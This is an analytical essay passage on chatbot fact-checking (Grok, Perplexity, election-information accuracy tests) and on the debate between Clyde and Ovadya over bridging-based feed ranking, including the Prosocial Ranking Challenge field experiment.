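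But Grok's answers often give little context. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Ovadya's engine would give readers reports to compare, while Grok mostly gives a verdict that readers must take on trust.

Grok's replies also typically reached small audiences, according to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), which examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. There was little overlap between the posts people asked Grok about and the posts that received Community Notes. About 77 percent of users had called on Grok only once.

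Judging Grok's accuracy is difficult because fact-checkers often disagree with one another. In an early version of *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues compared Grok and Perplexity with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later figure based on 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. On that measure Grok was nearly as good as another fact-checker, but the fact-checkers disagreed so often that many of these posts had no verdict everyone would accept. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite answers, one rating the post true and the other false, on 13.6 percent of the posts that both rated.

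People also choose their checker partly by politics. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Both groups were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both assistants rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the assistants' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Knowing that an answer came from Grok made Republicans and Democrats respond to it differently, but knowing that it came from Perplexity did not.

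### A chatbot with chosen sources

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a chatbot much more like Ovadya's engine. Its 705 American participants rated their trust in a set of political headlines, asked the chatbot about them, and then rated them again. The chatbot received each headline automatically, searched the web, gave a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and had instructions to cite at least three sources. The researchers restricted one version to left-leaning news outlets and another to right-leaning ones, and told each version to reflect the outlook of its outlets.

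Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the participant's. The main exception was that people gained less trust in a true headline from the other side when a chatbot from that side rated it true. This is encouraging for an engine whose users distrust whoever chose its sources, since a chatbot with slanted sources still moved most people's trust in the right direction. But because the chatbot gave its verdict first, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the sources. An engine that only listed reports might have a smaller effect.

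Wrong and inconclusive answers also changed people's trust. Participants had citations with a summary of each article, but these didn't reliably protect them. He and colleagues also cite preliminary research in which language models were as effective at strengthening belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it. If readers follow the assistant whether or not it is right, the benefit depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

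### How often the assistants are wrong

The error rate varies with the question. Chatbots were still getting practical facts about voting wrong before the November 2026 US midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Questions about them should be among the easiest, because election offices publish the answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, which Gardner describes in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In October, 13.9 percent of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

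Accuracy varied more by assistant than by question. One in three of Claude's answers about voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. A separate test in September, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), also found large differences between assistants. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for Grok 4.3 and 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

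Tests that ask broader questions have found higher error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 percent of the time, although it used only ten claims and chose them because they were false and spreading. These percentages aren't comparable, because a chatbot can make more errors in a long answer than in stating a registration deadline, and a set of known falsehoods is a deliberately hard test.

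Breaking news is especially difficult for these tools, and it is when people most want to check a post. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT on claims shortly before publishing its own articles about those claims. Some models wrongly identified pictures and footage as coming from Iran or Israel, and one identified a fake council poster as genuine. The engine's alert to fact-checkers is meant for cases like these, where no fact-check has been published yet, but it can't provide the missing context until somebody has done the reporting.

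The wording of a question also affects which sources an assistant uses, much as it affected the results of searches for "engineered famine". When the testers in Gardner's account asked about attack lines against candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of the sources the assistants cited. Local news rose to 31 percent. Partisan outlets, social media and fact-checkers also gained share, though partisan outlets still made up only 8.3 percent of the total. A person checking an enraging article is likely to ask in the article's terms, so an engine would need to rephrase the question before searching.

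## Austin Clyde's objection to bridging, Ovadya's reply and a six-month experiment

Austin Clyde criticizes Ovadya's work on bridging-based ranking, not contextualization engines. His criticism applies to an engine only if the engine orders its sources by agreement across political divides, as Ovadya's footnote suggests. It would not apply to an engine that listed reports about the hospital by date or by how directly they addressed the allegation.

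In February 2022 Clyde was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Chicago and a visiting fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. His article *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (2022), published by Tech Policy Press on February 17, responded to *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), a Belfer Center working paper that Ovadya had released two weeks earlier. Clyde agrees with Ovadya that engagement-based ranking and chronological feeds both serve democracy badly and, like Ovadya, wants more investment in repairing the harms of technology. They disagree about whether any number can stand in for citizens coming to understand one another.

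### Clyde's argument

Clyde compares bridging with mini-publics, in which a statistically diverse group of citizens spends a few days discussing a political issue with the help of a trained moderator and experts. Participants often change their minds, and the discussions tend to reduce polarization. But Clyde thinks a mini-public is democratic because its members leave with a considered opinion they can stand behind, whether or not they have moved closer to anyone. In his view, convergence is a by-product, so a feed that rewards posts for producing it would copy a side effect of mini-publics rather than what makes them democratic.

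Clyde is right that such a formula can't measure understanding. He took Ovadya to mean software that estimates how much understanding a post would create between groups. The Belfer Center paper had already suggested relying on patterns of reactions instead, which are even further from understanding. When raters at both ends of the viewpoint scale call Note A helpful, their ratings show that they liked it, but not whether they understand each other any better. Still, a feed has to put something first, and clicks are no closer to understanding than approval is. The comparison shows that a bridging feed can't replace deliberation, but not whether it would be better than the feeds people have now.

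Clyde also argues that a bridging algorithm treats citizens like people outside the deliberation room. The software weighs the competing views and users see only the resulting order, so they may miss what participants gain from working through a disagreement. This seems true, but it is equally true of every other feed. Clyde adds that an algorithm whose decisions can't be explained might violate the rights of minorities in political debate. Whether they can be explained depends partly on the algorithm's design. Twitter published the complete code for Birdwatch, so outsiders could check how it scored a note. But a formula that rewards agreement between two large camps will give low scores to a small group that both camps dislike, and publishing the code makes this easier to see without preventing it.

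The most serious charge is over-optimization, which means pursuing one measure so hard that other valuable things get lost. Clyde fears that a platform that ranks posts by how well they bridge could soften debate and silence some viewpoints. Should climate advocates, for instance, tone down news of coming changes? Clyde thinks that pluralism includes the freedom to dissent, and that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward".

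Suppose a climate scientist writes two posts about the same forecast. One gives the expected number of deaths from heat and blames a political party, while the other gives the temperature range and describes how farmers are adapting. If the party's supporters dislike the first post, a bridging feed will show the second to more people. The first post stays online, so "silencing" is too strong a word, but few people will scroll far enough to see it. The scientist may also notice which post did well and stop writing posts like the first, so even readers who wanted the blunt version would no longer get it.

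Engagement-based ranking also pressures the scientist, but toward the most alarming version. A bridging feed could therefore make climate news more accurate where the popular version exaggerates, but less accurate where the alarming version is correct. As with notes, nobody can tell the two cases apart by counting approval.

### Ovadya's reply

Ovadya expanded the working paper into his May 2022 report, in which he thanks Clyde and answers his objections, while noting that some of the criticism might no longer apply. He argues that no ranking is neutral, because every option affects what people write and who succeeds. Chronological feeds reward whoever posts most, even though they look hands-off. Letting people choose their own ranking gives readers more control, but probably does little to change what politicians and journalists gain from being divisive. Ovadya suggests that the most neutral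 option would include some bridging, to offset the pull toward division.

Ovadya's point that every ranking favors something is a good answer to anyone who thinks a platform can avoid choosing, but a weaker one to Clyde, who had already rejected engagement-based and chronological feeds and was objecting to what bridging rewards. It doesn't show that agreement is the right thing to favor.

Ovadya concedes that heavy-handed bridging might stifle the democratic process or hamper necessary activism. He calls for research on how to separate constructive from destructive conflict across a whole platform, and thinks the difference may show up in how users interact. Separating them by reactions alone will be hard, because a protest against a real injustice and a smear campaign can both win approval from one side and infuriate the other.

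Ideally, Ovadya would have deliberative bodies decide what ranking rewards, an approach he calls platform democracy. A representative sample of the affected population would hear from experts and interested parties and then decide, much as citizens' assemblies have considered climate policy in France. He doesn't fully trust politicians with this decision, because control over attention can help them keep power, or platforms, because they seek profit and need to protect their political allies. He accepts that an assembly might reject bridging.

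These assemblies are mini-publics, the institution Clyde offers as a model, and Ovadya had already recommended platform democracy in the February paper. They answer part of Clyde's objection, since citizens rather than engineers would decide the question after thinking about it. But most users still wouldn't take part, and the members could vote for a bridging formula without foreseeing which views it would rank lower.

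Ovadya wants platforms to make bridging the default without waiting for an assembly's approval. He also says that if governments write ranking requirements into law, those requirements should include bridging. In a footnote he argues that waiting would favor the status quo, although engagement-based ranking has no better claim to be the starting point. That is fair, but it means that platforms could introduce bridging before the safeguard against heavy-handed bridging is in place.

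### Problems that Ovadya and Thorburn added

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) examined these problems in more depth than Clyde had. They define the goal as more understanding and trust across divides, and they want to make conflict more productive rather than remove it. One signal they discuss is diverse approval, the principle behind Community Notes. It requires people to respond well to a post, but not to agree with it, so a dissenting argument could do well if its opponents respected it.

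They also explain that, under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. A platform could raise diverse approval by promoting puppy videos, which nearly everyone likes, without improving political debate. Measures can also conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which an intervention reduced hostility between parties but increased support for partisan violence. They recommend using a broad set of measures, which should catch some of these failures, though someone must still decide what to do when the measures conflict.

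*Bridging Systems* quotes Clyde's warning that bridging could interfere with processes a democracy needs, and adds that bridging may be too neutral a goal. People on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, so a post expressing it could score well by appealing to both sides. This is worse than the danger Clyde described, because the minority's own posts might fall in the rankings while attacks on it rose. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest limiting the kinds of bridging a system should encourage, but someone would again have to set those limits.

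They also warn that bridging alone may be too neutral when the quality of information matters far more than mutual understanding. This applies when someone asks an engine about the hospital, because they want to know what happened there.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment that supports treating agreement and accuracy as separate goals. The researchers had 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading feeds of three posts. Showing people posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved increased consensus in some cases. Feeds chosen to improve the group's accuracy led to more accurate factual judgments than random or engagement-based feeds did. Feeds of posts popular with the reader's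 own side produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, although readers rated those feeds as more insightful.

A feed of three posts is very small, so the result may not hold over months of ordinary use. But it suggests that an engine should choose reports for their reliability and use agreement, at most, to rank reports of similar quality.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of such rankings on real platforms took place around the 2024 US presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group that kept the platform's own ranking. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers. Participants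 answered surveys when they joined, just before the election and just before the January inauguration, though only 3,739 completed the last survey.

The main outcome was affective polarization, or dislike of the other political side. The researchers combined how warmly people felt toward each party on a 100-point scale with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other, which averaged about 40 points, narrowed by 1.5 points. The fall in the combined measure was statistically significant, but the 1.5-point change narrowly missed the usual threshold.

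The effect is small. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so Stray and colleagues equate the change with reversing two and a half years of growth. They point out that other interventions have an average effect of 5.4 degrees, but most of those are single sessions whose effects may not last, whereas a platform can keep using a ranking indefinitely.

The effect on platform use was also small. Daily active use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences. Their news knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

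The table gives the results for each ranking in standard deviations. A negative number is a good result for polarization but a bad one for the other two outcomes. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarization | Reported experience | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | 0.041 |
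| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 |
| Add News | Added posts from credible news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 |

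Diverse Approval is the closest to Ovadya's method, and its effect on polarization could easily have been due to chance. It was also only an approximation, because it used a language model to predict whether average Republicans and average Democrats would find a post valuable, interesting and engaging, rather than counting real people's approval. The researchers had not systematically validated the model's answers. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the experiment was too small to tell the five rankings apart. Diverse Approval may therefore have worked as well as the others or not at all. The overall reduction in polarization is better evidence that some change to feeds can help than that Ovadya's method does.

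### What the added news did

Add News is the closest of the five to supplying context. It drew on 95 outlets that both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, another rating company, considered reliable. A quarter of the posts it selected came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The software matched them to subjects the user had already been seeing and added them without removing other posts. They made up at most 15 percent of the feed.

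This ranking produced the largest estimated reduction in polarization, 0.044 standard deviations, but there is no sign that it increased people's knowledge of the news. The estimated effect on knowledge is negative but not statistically significant, and the margin of error makes a gain above about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. Stray and colleagues designed the ranking to increase knowledge, and they call the lack of an effect surprising.

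The knowledge test may have missed some learning. Each survey showed people five recent political headlines, some altered to be false, and asked which events had happened. Someone whose feed had gained several good articles about local schools would score no better. Add News also had technical problems. It did not start on Facebook until October 21, and its collection of new Facebook posts broke down around the week of October 29, when the pre-election survey began.

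Add News also differs from an engine in that it matched articles to a person's interests, not to a particular claim, and nobody had asked for them. The result gives reason to doubt that more good journalism in a feed will make people better informed, but it is weak evidence about a reader who asks about the hospital and gets reports on that hospital. The worse experiences are a warning for any tool that adds context unasked. The researchers suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that the new posts displaced ones they valued.

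### Dissent and the behavior of authors

The experiment did not test Clyde's main fear, that bridging would suppress minority or dissenting views. None of the reported outcomes measures how many readers such views lost. The researchers could start to test this by comparing how often dissenting posts appeared in the altered feeds and in the control group's. They recorded 196 million items that participants saw, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had not yet analyzed the text when it announced the results.

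The rankings' designs give some reason for concern. The re-ranking that significantly reduced polarization marked posts down for "fearmongering", which Stray and colleagues define as deliberately arousing fear or alarm about an issue. It also marked down anger at people who seem to violate the author's moral standards. Clyde's climate advocate could lose points for both, even if everything in the post was true. Challenging Stereotypes would not insert posts that were strongly partisan or excessively pessimistic. Diverse Approval went beyond reordering and replaced the political and social posts among those it processed in the main feed. The originals stayed on the platform, but for someone reading that feed the effect was much like a takedown.

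The experiment also could not show how authors would adapt if a whole platform adopted one of these rankings, because the participants were a tiny part of each platform's audience and a politician or journalist had no reason to write differently for them. Stray and colleagues expect platform-wide use to reduce polarization more, partly because people who are less polarized share less polarizing material and partly because prominent authors would start writing for the new ranking.

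Clyde's fear also depends on authors writing what a feed rewards. If they do, some will drop their insults and others will drop true but unwelcome forecasts. An extension on a few thousand computers can't show which change would be larger. Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. Authors there will have little reason to adapt unless many readers choose these feeds.
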